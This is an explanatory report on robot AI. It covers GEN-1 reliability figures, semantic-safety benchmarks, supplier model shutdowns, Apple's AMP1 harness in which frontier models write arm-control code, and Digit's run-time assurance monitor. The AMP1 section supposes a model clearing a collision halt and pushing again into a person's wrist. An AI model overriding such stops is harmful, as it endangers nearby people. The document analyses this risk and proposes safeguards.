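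GEN-1's 99% is much higher, but Generalist fine-tuned the model for each task, using about an hour of robot data per result. Unusually, the model's pretraining used no robot data. It used half a million hours of data from devices that people wore during everyday activities. Generalist reports an average of 64% for its previous model and 19% for policies trained from scratch. The 19% probably understates what a narrow policy could do, since a company that wanted one could collect more than an hour of data and choose a network suited to a small dataset.

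Generalist also published the lengths of some uninterrupted runs. The robot folded 86 T-shirts, packed over 100 phones, and serviced over 200 robot vacuums. It also folded over 200 boxes, packed blocks more than 1,800 times, and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. By the rule from the previous section, 1,800 successes without a failure would put a task's failure rate below about one in 600, but 86 would only put it below about one in 29. These limits assume that the company didn't select its best runs.

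The run lengths also suggest that the average success rate obscures large differences between tasks. A robot with a 99% success rate would have about a one in 70 million chance of packing blocks 1,800 times without a failure, so block packing must be far more reliable than the average, unless the company counted a fumble that the robot corrected as a success. Generalist says that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

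### What broad knowledge can add to safety

A speed limit protects people from being hit hard by a robot's arm, whatever the arm is carrying, but it doesn't stop the robot from slowly handing a cup of boiling water to a toddler. To avoid that, the robot has to recognise the steam, the cup and the child, and work out why the combination is dangerous. Researchers call avoiding this kind of harm semantic safety. Web pretraining gives a model information about scalds and choking, which a narrow policy trained only to move cups lacks.

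How useful this is depends on where the robot works. Engineers can write rules for the few hazards in a fenced parcel cell, but nobody could list every hazard in a home in advance. The case for a broad model is therefore strongest in homes and hospitals, where a mistake can also do the most harm.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, introduced a test of this knowledge called ASIMOV. The researchers also gave models written rules, or "constitutions", and had software amend the rules when they led to poor answers.

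Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0. They used an AI model to turn injury reports from American hospital emergency departments into short scenarios, and had five people label each one. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury, judge its severity, and predict whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk.

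In other questions, the model has to identify the last moment in a generated video at which a robot could have prevented an injury. A third set tests whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. For example, the instructions might set a limit of 10 kilograms per arm, require both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms, and rule out anything heavier. The model then has to look at a picture and point to the objects the robot may lift.

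| Material | What the model had to judge | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average |
| | Whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct on average |
| | Effect of a proposed action | 74% correct for the best models |
| | Severity after the action | 66% correct for the best models |
| 287 videos | Last moment to intervene | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
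| 164 pictures with rules | Objects the robot may handle | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The averages cover GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. These models were good at naming a danger described to them, but much worse at judging how an action would affect it. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Gemini's fell much less. Better video training may explain this, but Gemini may also have benefited because the videos came from Google's own generator.

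The scores could be too high or too low for a robot today. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed, so the test leaves out many of the hard cases. They also found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower, and a robot that has to react quickly may need a small model. But all the models improved when they had more time to reason, and newer ones have since replaced those in the table. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperforms ER 1.6 and other frontier models at following safety instructions and at noticing people nearby.

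Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test that is closer to a robot's actual work. It measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to an action model, recognises an impossible task, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

### From a correct answer to a safe movement

Jindal and colleagues give the model written questions that indicate a possible danger. A robot clearing a table gets no such prompt and has to notice the steam while doing another task.

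The knowledge also has to reach whatever controls the arm. Suppose someone tells a robot running π0.5, "Clear the table, but keep the mug level because the tea is hot." The model may interpret this correctly and still write the subtask "pick up the mug". The part that generates the movement then works from those four words and the images, so the warning is lost unless the images show that the tea is hot. Google's split between ER 2 and the action model carries a similar risk, because a warning that ER 2 leaves out of its command doesn't reach the action model as text.

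Finally, the arm has to carry out the movement properly. A robot that correctly decides to move a hot mug out of a child's reach could still drop it on the way.

Systems do worse on safety tests that involve planning or action than on question-and-answer tests. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one benchmark in which the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. In another, many systems noticed a hazard but still made an unsafe plan. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) scored success and safety separately. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the planning models, but it completed the task unsafely in 41% of its runs. Relatively few runs by the models that generated movements were both successful and safe, and many of their failed runs were also unsafe.

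Models that follow language can also be misled through language.

Google doesn't offer its models as a substitute for a safety function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about version 1.5, says that stopping for people who come close "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed once the area was clear, but The Gadgeteer's *Google’s Gemini Robotics ER 2 Wants to Run the Whole Robot Crew* notes that Google hasn't published a success rate for this.

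The terms of use in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) are stricter still. They prohibit safety-critical applications, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that would rule out much ordinary robot work near people. The model's semantic knowledge may well prevent some accidents, but the robot maker has to design the machine as if that knowledge could fail at any time.

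### When the supplier replaces the model

Google (2026) announced on 30 July, the day it launched ER 2, that it would shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August 2026. The announcement appeared in the release notes for its online service. Google had released ER 1.6 on 14 April, so it planned to offer the model for about four and a half months. It gave 32 days' notice of the shutdown, compared with 16 days for the previous model, ER 1.5, which it shut down on 30 April. The notes record the ER 1.5 shutdown but have no such entry for ER 1.6.

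A developer would have had trouble planning for this, because on 1 June Google's *Gemini deprecations* still listed no shutdown date for ER 1.6. After a shutdown, according to the same page, the model is completely switched off. However, Google had labelled both models as previews, and a company that builds a product on a preview should expect changes.

Switching to ER 2 is easy for a programmer. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* tells developers to replace the old model's name with the new one in their code. Testing takes much longer, because the earlier results apply to a model the robot no longer uses. A robot maker that had completed 3,000 failure-free runs would have to start the count again. At three minutes a run and eight hours a day, one robot would need nearly 19 working days. If nothing went wrong, the runs would just fit into 32 days' notice, but they would not fit into 16 days.

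Better average scores don't remove the need to retest, as Toyota's cup task showed. ER 2 could misread a gauge that ER 1.6 always read correctly. It may also phrase its commands differently, which may change how the action model below it responds, even though that model is unchanged.

Evidence about an independent protective stop or a speed cap remains valid after the switch to a new model. A robot maker can also save time by running recorded images through both models while the old one is still available, then focusing physical tests on the cases where the outputs differ. This won't catch every problem, because a different output early in a job can lead to situations missing from the recordings.

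An automatic model replacement can be harder to notice than a shutdown. A shutdown gives the software an error, so the robot can stop, but after a replacement the robot keeps working with a model that nobody has tested on it. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. Google hasn't announced this for its robotics models, but the practice would matter to anyone who uses a general model as a robot's planner.

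### Keeping a frozen copy

A buyer can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the model. If a supplier publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), as Physical Intelligence does for some models, the buyer can store them and run the same version for years. An on-device copy can offer the same stability if the contract lets the buyer keep using it. The problem comes from renting access to a model on someone else's servers, so it doesn't affect every foundation model or outside supplier.

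A company that retrains an in-house policy also has to retest it, but it can choose when and keep the old version running until the new one passes.

Freezing the model also has disadvantages. The buyer misses improvements, which can be large. On-Device 2's success rate after adaptation was more than twice its predecessor's on the Dexmate and eight times as high on the SO101. The buyer also has to deal with any faults that appear later, perhaps without the supplier's help. Freezing the model doesn't prevent site drift either.

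With Google's models, a buyer may be able to freeze only part of the system. Google DeepMind recommends pairing On-Device 2 with an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, but it supplies its own such model, ER 2, only as an online service. A robot maker could keep the model that moves the arm unchanged for years, but in that time Google could replace the model meant to recognise that a cup is full of boiling water. If the robot lost its network connection, it could go on moving cups without that check.

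## Apple's experiment with general AI models in direct control of a robot arm

Supplied robot models such as π0.5 usually need fine-tuning for a new robot. In Apple's November 2026 experiments, Bagherieh and colleagues used general frontier models without this fine-tuning. Their harness, AMP1, gave the models each task as a plain instruction.

### The control loop

In each turn, the model writes Python code and the harness runs it. The code can fetch camera images, measure objects or move the arm. The harness returns the results, including any images the code displayed, and the model writes the next piece of code.

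*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) explains that a control program a model writes in advance handles only the cases the program checks for. With AMP1, the model gets the result of each movement and can abandon its plan.

To move the arm, the code lists waypoints. Each one gives a position and angle for the gripper, an arrival time, and whether the fingers should be open or closed. The harness fills in the path between waypoints $p_{i-1}$ and $p_i$ with a smooth curve, for which the standard formula is

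$$p = p_{i-1} + (10u^3 - 15u^4 + 6u^5)\,(p_i - p_{i-1}),$$

where $u$ goes from 0 to 1 over the allotted time. On a 20-centimetre move, the gripper covers only about 2 centimetres in the first quarter of the time, then speeds up, and slows down again before it arrives.

The harness rejects a movement if the arm can't reach a point on the path or if a joint would turn too fast, but not if the arm would hit something. To detect collisions, the model has to request a separate check, which compares spheres drawn around the arm with a rough 3D map of the scene.

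The basic version of AMP1 has no ready-made functions for grasping, pushing or placing. The model works out each grasp itself, and it normally starts every episode with no code or notes from earlier ones.

### A banana and a bowl

Bagherieh and colleagues document one simulated episode turn by turn. Claude Opus 5.5 was told to put a banana in a bowl and needed eight turns to do it.

The model first read the instruction, listed the objects and looked at two camera views. In the second turn it fitted a box around the banana's measured points. It then planned a grasp, aiming for the measured point nearest the banana's centre, because the centre of a curved object can lie outside it. A collision check on the planned path showed that the gripper would touch both the banana and the table. In the fourth turn the model accepted contact with the banana, raised the grasp slightly to avoid the table,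 and moved the arm.

The wrist camera then showed the banana between the fingers, so the model closed the gripper and lifted. During the lift, the gripper's reading rose from 0.28 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). The fingers had closed further, so the model concluded that the banana had slipped or rotated. It located the bowl again, estimated that the banana now hung about 7 centimetres below the gripper, and carried it high enough to clear the rim. In the last turn, the model opened the fingers.

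In a harder task on the physical robot, the model was told to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl lay upside down on a flat bin and was too wide for the gripper. In one episode, the model slid the bowl until its rim stuck out past the edge of the bin, then gripped the rim from the side. In another, it dragged the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

Nobody had programmed either strategy. This flexibility is AMP1's main appeal, but it also makes the robot harder to assess in advance. An engineer listing the arm's likely movements might well have left out dropping a bowl onto a plate, which may be fine with plastic dishes but could break porcelain ones.

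### 104 successes in 108 trials

The physical trials used Opus 5.5 and twelve tasks. Each method had nine attempts at each task, three on each of three robot stations. The competitors were π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, a WAM from Black Forest Labs. The table shows seven of the tasks and the overall totals. The times are averages for successful runs of AMP1 with fault recovery.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX | AMP1, no recovery | AMP1, with recovery | AMP1's time |
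|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and banana into a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 s |
| Canned food into a bin | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 208 s |
| Lemons and an orange onto a plate | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 190 s |
| All tools except the hammer into a bin | 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 403 s |
| Pour cubes onto a plate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 235 s |
| Upside-down bowl onto a plate | 2 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 484 s |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 601 s |
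| All twelve tasks (108 trials) | 30 | 49 | 94 | 104 | 280 s |

The two "AMP1" columns differ in what happened after a collision made the arm's controller halt the motion. In the main trials, AMP1 could clear the fault and continue, while a halt ended the trial for π0.5 and FLUX. Under the same rule as the other two, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials, still nearly twice FLUX's total. But its reduction in failures drops from the paper's claimed factors of 15 and 20 to about 4 and 6, and FLUX beats it seven to three on the canned food. Bagherieh and colleagues don't report how π0.5 and FLUX would have done with automatic recovery.

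The time limit also favoured AMP1. Each method had five minutes per trial, but the clock stopped while AMP1's model was reasoning. On four of the twelve tasks, AMP1's successful runs took more than five minutes on average, including reasoning time. Many of those runs would have counted as failures if the clock had kept running.

The researchers used a tool to restore the same starting scene for every method. Unlike Toyota, they don't mention hiding the method from the operators, who would easily recognise an arm that stands still for minutes at a time anyway. A method that succeeds in all nine attempts at a task could still have a true failure rate of up to 28%, so the overall totals are more reliable than the results for single tasks.

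### No policy trained for the job

Bagherieh and colleagues do not report fine-tuning π0.5 or FLUX on the twelve tasks, although they placed the cameras roughly where they had been in the baselines' training. The trials therefore compare three broad systems on unfamiliar tasks. Fine-tuning greatly improved Toyota's pretrained model on some tasks, so π0.5 and FLUX might also have improved greatly if fine-tuned on some demonstrations.

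The trials did not include a narrow system built for one site, such as ACT trained on a few hundred demonstrations of packing these particular cans into this bin, or a conventional picking program written for the same task. The result is strong evidence for AMP1 when the job changes with every instruction, but it doesn't show whether AMP1 would beat an in-house system on a job that stays the same.

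Two simulated benchmarks come a little closer. On LIBERO-PRO, AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95.2% of episodes, compared with 34.9% for a π0.5 model fine-tuned on demonstrations from the original benchmark. However, LIBERO-PRO moves the objects or changes the instruction, and a fixed workstation avoids those variations. On robosuite, AMP1 succeeded in all 700 episodes, while programs that human experts wrote and debugged succeeded 82.6% of the time. The margin is impressive, but those programs lacked the years of warehouse results that Amazon's software has.

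### The simulated tasks

RoboLab-120 has 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each. AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, compared with 49.2% for the leading VLA, BiMind v0.5, and 42.9% for the leading WAM, FLUX 3 Action. The best learned policy of any type, Lakeside, reached 51.0%.

Most VLAs and WAMs use ordinary colour images, while AMP1 also received exact depth measurements and camera positions. This extra information explains little of the gap, because Opus 5.5 scored 82.8% with it and 75.8% without it. AMP1 also handled vague instructions better, which reduced FLUX's score to 28.4% and Argon's only to 84.0%.

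The researchers examined all 173 of Argon's failures and attributed 121 to the benchmark. In 44 of these, the scoring software rejected a correct result. One task, for example, was to put cartons "on the box", but the software checked whether they were inside it, even though the box was closed. In the other 77, the object was too wide, heavy or awkward for an ordinary grasp. On the 95 tasks without either problem, Argon succeeded 96.2% of the time.

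That figure shouldn't be compared with BiMind's 49.2%, because Bagherieh and colleagues did not examine the other policies' failures in the same way, and faulty scoring could have counted some of those policies' successes as failures too. It is also debatable whether an object wider than the gripper is a fault in the test, since warehouses contain such objects and AMP1 sometimes did lift them, for instance by putting one finger through the hole in a bagel.

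Five more failures happened because Google's safety filter blocked a request to Gemini in the middle of the task, and automatic retries did not get it through. A company that rents a model would have to plan for the model being cut off while the arm is holding something.

### Testing the model and harness together

With the same harness, the success rate on RoboLab-120 was 35.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, 51.6% for the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% for Opus 5.5. Across all 13 models tested, success rates ranged from 12.8% to 85.6%. A higher reasoning setting raised Opus 5.5's success rate by 14.6 percentage points.

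The harness can matter as much as the model. Researchers at NVIDIA built one called Astranomy, in which the model chooses one small movement at a time and can't run code. With Opus 5.5, Astranomy succeeded in 25.3% of attempts on 30 of the RoboLab tasks, while AMP1 succeeded in 84.7% on the same tasks with the same model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in a harness built by another team, succeeded more often when the budget per attempt was ten times larger.

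| Model | Harness | RoboLab tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Astranomy | 30 | 25.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | AMP1 | Same 30 | 84.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Other team, standard budget | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Other team, ten times the budget | 120 | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Astranomy | 120 | 74.8% |

Opus 5.5 therefore has no single success rate as a robot controller. An evaluation applies only to the model, reasoning setting, harness, cameras and budget tested, and changing any of these calls for a new test. Someone who had tried only Astranomy could have concluded that Opus 5.5 was useless for this work.

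Extra help in the harness can also lower performance. Bagherieh and colleagues added routines that plan and carry out a grasp or placement on request. The weakest model gained 17.6 points, but the four strongest all did worse, by up to 7.5 points. The routines retry internally and return only success or failure, so a strong model gets no information about what went wrong and can't correct it.

Four months earlier, Anthropic researchers had reached a similar conclusion about interfaces in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). They had models steer a simulated arm with individual motion commands, and the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. AMP1 scored much higher on a related benchmark, but it used newer models and a more capable harness, so the higher scores can't be credited to the models alone.

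Outside researchers may also be unable to describe a rented model fully. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) lists the numerical precision at which each policy ran, but GPT-6 Astra's is listed as "Not disclosed". If the supplier changed that setting, a robot maker might not find out until the results changed.

### Collisions and restarts

Most of AMP1's difficulties in the physical trials came from collisions, mainly with the table, the walls of the bin and the arm itself. The collision check is approximate because its model of the robot leaves out cables and camera mounts, and because small errors in camera calibration shift everything on the map.

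After a halt, AMP1 could call one function to read the arm's state and another to request recovery, then plan a different movement. This helped most with the canned food, where the gripper works close to the walls of the bin. Successes on that task rose from three to nine.

Automatic recovery improves productivity because nobody has to walk over and reset the arm. But the arm's controller estimates force and can't identify what the arm has hit. Hitting a steel can may produce much the same rise in force as hitting someone's wrist. If the model mistakes the wrist for the bin wall, it can clear the fault and push again.

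A safer design could let the model recover from a halt only while a separate sensor confirms that nobody is within reach, and otherwise require a person to reset the arm. It could also limit how many times the arm recovers automatically, since repeated halts suggest that the model is interpreting the scene incorrectly. Conventional code can enforce both rules without relying on the model.

The published scores don't help much in assessing this risk. For the physical trials, Bagherieh and colleagues don't report how often the arm collided or with how much force. With recovery, a run in which the arm hit the bin twice and then packed every can counts as a success, just as a run with no collisions does.

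### The code as evidence

When a vision-language-action model (VLA) fails, an engineer has the camera images and a stream of movement numbers. With AMP1, the engineer also has the model's written reasoning, the code for every movement, the error messages and the gripper readings. In the banana episode, the jump in the gripper reading from 0.28 to 0.55 shows when the grasp changed.

This record can expose faults in the hardware. In one task on the physical robot, the gripper didn't line up with the knob of a drawer. The model closed the gripper to measure the gap, attributed it to camera calibration, and shifted its commands by 3.5 centimetres. A technician who read the record would know which camera to recalibrate. If nobody read it, the robot would keep working and the camera could drift further unnoticed.

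The code is good evidence of what the model commanded. The written reasoning is weaker evidence of why, because it is also model output and may omit whatever determined the choice. The reasoning can also be wrong about the world. While searching for a yellow block, the model wrote that the block was probably under an upturned mug, but the next image showed it behind the mug. In most of the episodes that the scoring software wrongly rejected, the model ended the run on the assumption that it had succeeded, and the reviewers agreed that it had, but a robot's statement that it has finished still can't replace an independent check.

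The code also does not show how the model interpreted an image. A line that sends the gripper to a particular point shows which point the model chose, but not how it arrived at that choice, because the model's neural network has far too many parameters to inspect.

Repairs are also harder to make permanent. In a conventional program, an engineer can correct a bad line and test the fix. AMP1 writes new code for each episode, and the researchers left settings such as output randomness at the suppliers' defaults, so a second run from the same starting scene may produce different code. An engineer can add a warning to the instructions, but has to test whether the model follows it.

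### Speed and cost

Successful AMP1 runs averaged 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning and image processing. π0.5 and FLUX averaged 62 and 44 seconds, but only over the tasks that each could do. The cube and banana tasks allow a fairer comparison because all three methods succeeded every time. On these, π0.5 took 26 seconds, FLUX 30 and AMP1 182. AMP1 would still have taken 44 seconds if the model had responded instantly.

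At that pace AMP1 would move about 40 objects an hour, while Amazon's stowing robot averaged 224 on a different and arguably harder job. AMP1 also can't change a movement partway through, which is acceptable for cans on a table but not for a parcel sliding off a conveyor.

The delay rules out direct control of a robot that has to balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a walking robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4, even without reasoning. Even when the researchers paused the simulator between commands to remove the effect of the delay, no model got a fallen humanoid back on its feet.

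The model fees depend heavily on the harness. A RoboLab episode cost $1.39 on average with AMP1 and Opus 5.5, compared with $36.40 with Astranomy and GPT-6 Astra. If each product took one episode, stowing the 224 products that Amazon's robot stows in an hour would cost about $311 in fees at AMP1's rate. In a separate study, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), direct control used 1.132 billion tokens for 50 attempts, or about 23 million per attempt.

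Bagherieh and colleagues expect these costs to fall quickly, citing estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability drops about tenfold a year. At that rate, the $311 would fall to about $3 in two years. Lower prices wouldn't necessarily shorten the wait for the model's answers, which is the bigger obstacle in a warehouse. The researchers suggest planning the next movement while the arm carries out the current one, and reusing code that has already worked.

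### Practice without retraining

To test code reuse, the researchers gave AMP1 a folder where the model could keep notes and programs between episodes. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two arms. Without practice, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 26.4% of attempts, even though each instruction came with a description of the scene and the scoring rules.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), by another team, reports a similar level of performance with a different model. GPT-6 Astra scored 22.48%, just ahead of DM0.5, the best of 40 published policies at the time, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88%. On tasks that needed precision, Astra scored 4%, compared with 16.75% for DM0.5.

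With the folder, Opus 5.5 practised each task up to 48 times and was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. One task was to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row. The model compared images from a failed attempt and a successful one, found that the tile had been upside down in the failed attempt, and recorded which end was the top. Its success rate on new arrangements of that task rose from 10% to 100%. Across all the tasks, its success rate reached 84.1%, and the number of requests to the model roughly halved.

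The researchers repeated the practice five times per task and kept the best version, so a single round would probably give a lower figure. Practice on a real robot would also need someone to reset the scene and judge each result.

The division between supplied and in-house systems is less clear here, because the operator rents the model but can keep, read and edit the notes and code from practice, which are ordinary files. The files can also work with another model: Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% after its own practice and 42.7% with the files Opus 5.5 had written. If a supplier withdrew a model, the operator would have to retest the replacement, but it wouldn't lose everything its robots had learned.

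### Google's work and combined systems

Google is developing both general and robot-specific models. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows Argon using an arm to turn a mug upright and put a napkin inside. The prompt gives Argon ready-made commands for grasping and placing, so its control is less direct than in AMP1. In another demonstration, a four-legged Spot robot has to step on the pedal of a bin and drop a can inside. Argon first builds a simulation of the bin and practises balancing on three legs.

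Four weeks later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new VLA, so Google evidently still sees a use for specialised robot models. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes the "astonishing ability" of general models to run robots, linking to another Google post, on a model called Gemini Hydrogen, but calls reliability the core need. An arm working around the clock at AMP1's average speed could attempt about 300 tasks a day, and about 11 of them would fail at AMP1's failure rate in the trials.

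These demonstrations and the studies of GPT-6 Astra used different harnesses and mostly different tasks from Apple's physical trials, so they don't replicate them. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) criticizes the early Astra reports for concentrating on particular benchmarks or settings and so giving only a partial account of what the model can do.

Several teams are trying to combine a general model's judgement with a faster policy. In the study that counted tokens, GPT-6 Astra corrected the target and prepared the contact, then π0.5 carried out the movement. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo and used a little over half as many tokens as Astra alone. But Berman and colleagues found that a VLA generally did better by itself than with a general model overseeing it, though the strongest general models helped on tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone.

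Bagherieh and colleagues propose using successful AMP1 runs as training data for a smaller policy. A company could let the slow general model work out how to pack a new product, then train a narrow policy on the recordings and run it on site. The company would still have to test the narrow policy from the beginning, because a policy trained on AMP1's successes may not recover from mistakes as AMP1 can.

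## Agility's Digit: a separate safety system around learned control

Nobody can fully verify the policies in the previous sections, from Digit's small walking controller to the general models in Apple's trials. Engineers often reply that this isn't necessary if a simpler, independent system can stop the robot or limit its movements, because then they only need to prove that system reliable.

Agility Robotics is building such a system for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. Digit has so far worked behind barriers, and Agility wants the next version to work in the same space as people. Agility is also the first company to use Halos for Robotics, safety hardware and software that NVIDIA launched in June 2026. Digit is a hard test of the argument because a two-legged robot can fall over when switched off.

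### Propose, check, take over

The general method is called run-time assurance. A monitor checks commands from an untrusted controller, which can be any policy, before they reach the motors. If a command fails the check, a trusted controller takes over and brings the robot to a safe state, usually by braking.

The monitor has to check that the arm could still stop inside its cell after each proposed movement. Suppose an arm needs 8 centimetres to brake and is 10 centimetres from the edge of the cell. If the policy proposes moving another 3 centimetres, the monitor has to reject the proposal, because the arm would still be inside the cell but would have only 7 centimetres left to brake.

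Let $R$ be the set of states from which the trusted controller can still stop the robot safely. With $u_p$ for the proposed command and $u_t$ for the trusted controller's command, the robot carries out

$$u = \begin{cases} u_p & \text{if every state it could lead to is in } R \\ u_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the robot starts in $R$, every accepted command keeps it there, and after a rejected command the trusted controller can still stop it. This reasoning holds for any policy, however large or badly trained. But it assumes that the monitor measures the robot's surroundings correctly, that its predictions cover everything that could happen next, and that the trusted controller works.

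### A speed limit that depends on distance

For a robot approaching a person, the monitor can convert distance into a speed limit. A simple version is

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min}),$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $d$ the distance between them, $d_{\min}$ the distance it must keep, and $\alpha$ a number that sets how quickly the limit rises with distance. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the person is 1.0 metre away and the minimum is 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to $2 \times (1.0 - 0.5) = 1.0$ metre a second. At 0.75 metres the limit is 0.5 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres it is zero.

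If the person stands still, an ideal robot that obeys this rule never reaches the minimum distance, because

$$d(t) - d_{\min} \ge \big(d(0) - d_{\min}\big)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

After one second, for example, it is still at least 0.57 metres away.

This robot measures distance and changes speed instantly. A real robot might take 0.2 seconds to process a sensor reading, and at 1.0 metre a second it travels 0.2 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 0.5 metres to stop. It ends up 0.3 metres from the person, which is 0.2 metres too close.

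The monitor therefore has to subtract both distances first. With $T$ for the delay and $a$ for the braking rate, the limit becomes

$$v \le \alpha\left(d - d_{\min} - vT - \frac{v^2}{2a}\right).$$

Solving this for $v$ gives about 0.52 metres a second, roughly half the original figure. If the person is walking towards the robot at a brisk 1.6 metres a second, they cover another $1.6\,(T + v/a)$ metres while the robot reacts and brakes.

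| What the limit allows for | Highest speed at 1.0 m |
|---|---|
| Distance only | 1.00 m/s |
| Sensing delay | 0.71 m/s |
| Sensing delay and braking | 0.52 m/s |
| Delay, braking and a person walking closer | 0.08 m/s |

To move at 1.0 metre a second under the last rule, the robot would need about 3.6 metres of clear space.

Commercial monitors already use distance this way. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) describes one that fits around an existing industrial robot. It measures distances with light, lets the robot run at full speed when the area is clear, slows it as a person approaches and stops it if they come too close.

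### How Digit stops

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed Digit's safety system in stages. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard.

Agility next put a safety PLC, the small dedicated computer described in the first section, inside the robot. The PLC can intervene when the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision. In March 2025 Agility also announced a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. Even so, every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind barriers.

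Those barriers limit sales. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. Learned software and several sensors detect people. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, would say only that the sensors are of a few different vision-based types. If someone is some distance away, the robot moves aside or waits. If they come very close, it can fold its legs and sit down. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* reports that an independent safety controller triggers the response when a person is dangerously near. Lights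 and sounds also warn people before the robot moves.

Agility calls this cooperative safety, meaning people and robots share a space but keep their distance. In Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then at Agility, contrasted it with collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time. She said no humanoid robot was even cooperatively safe yet.

### What Halos adds

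Digit 5's software for detecting people runs on IGX Thor, the computer at the centre of Halos. The computer also runs demanding AI software, which could crash or use up all the processing time. NVIDIA therefore gave the chip a "safety island", a small processor with its own power supply, clock and connections. In one configuration, software also divides the main processor into two isolated parts, one for AI programs and one for safety-critical programs.

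Halos can also process views from outside the robot. An open-source design called Outside-In Safety uses cameras mounted around the site, which could show a person approaching from behind a rack.

This isolation helps keep Agility's own detection software running, but it doesn't make the software better at recognising a person.

Companies tend to describe planned certification and finished certification in similar language. For Digit and Halos, the position is as follows.

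| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Digit's safety PLC and category 1 stop | In use; Agility says the PLC's functions meet performance level d |
| An earlier Digit at a customer's warehouse | Passed a field evaluation by a recognised test laboratory |
| Halos Core, the base software | Certified to automotive safety standards, according to NVIDIA; early access for robots |
| IGX Thor and Halos software in robots | Under inspection for "certification readiness" in June 2026 |
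| Digit 5's detection of people | Agility is still assembling the safety evidence |
| Digit 5 as a whole | European CE marking expected; general sale planned by the end of 2027 |

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes Digit as "regulatory-approved" based on its field evaluation, but acknowledges that such evaluations apply only to the site where they take place. The evaluation also covered a robot behind barriers, so it is not evidence that Digit can work safely without them.

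NVIDIA's own accounts differ as well. Its technical article says that outside assessments confirm compliance for both cars and robots. Its launch announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) says that the testing company TÜV Rheinland is still inspecting the robot platform, while another, TÜV SÜD, has inspected the chip and base software against a car standard. NVIDIA's own accredited laboratory will examine Digit's safety software, but only to prepare it for certification by another organization. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that early access to Digit 5 should begin in the first half of 2027.

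### What performance level d promises

ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). A designer works out the level a function needs from how badly someone could be hurt if it failed, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way.

At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure is between 0.00001% and 0.0001% per hour, or one failure in every one to ten million hours, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A dangerous failure means that a safety function wouldn't work when needed, for example that the robot wouldn't stop. Nobody is hurt unless the function is needed during the failure.

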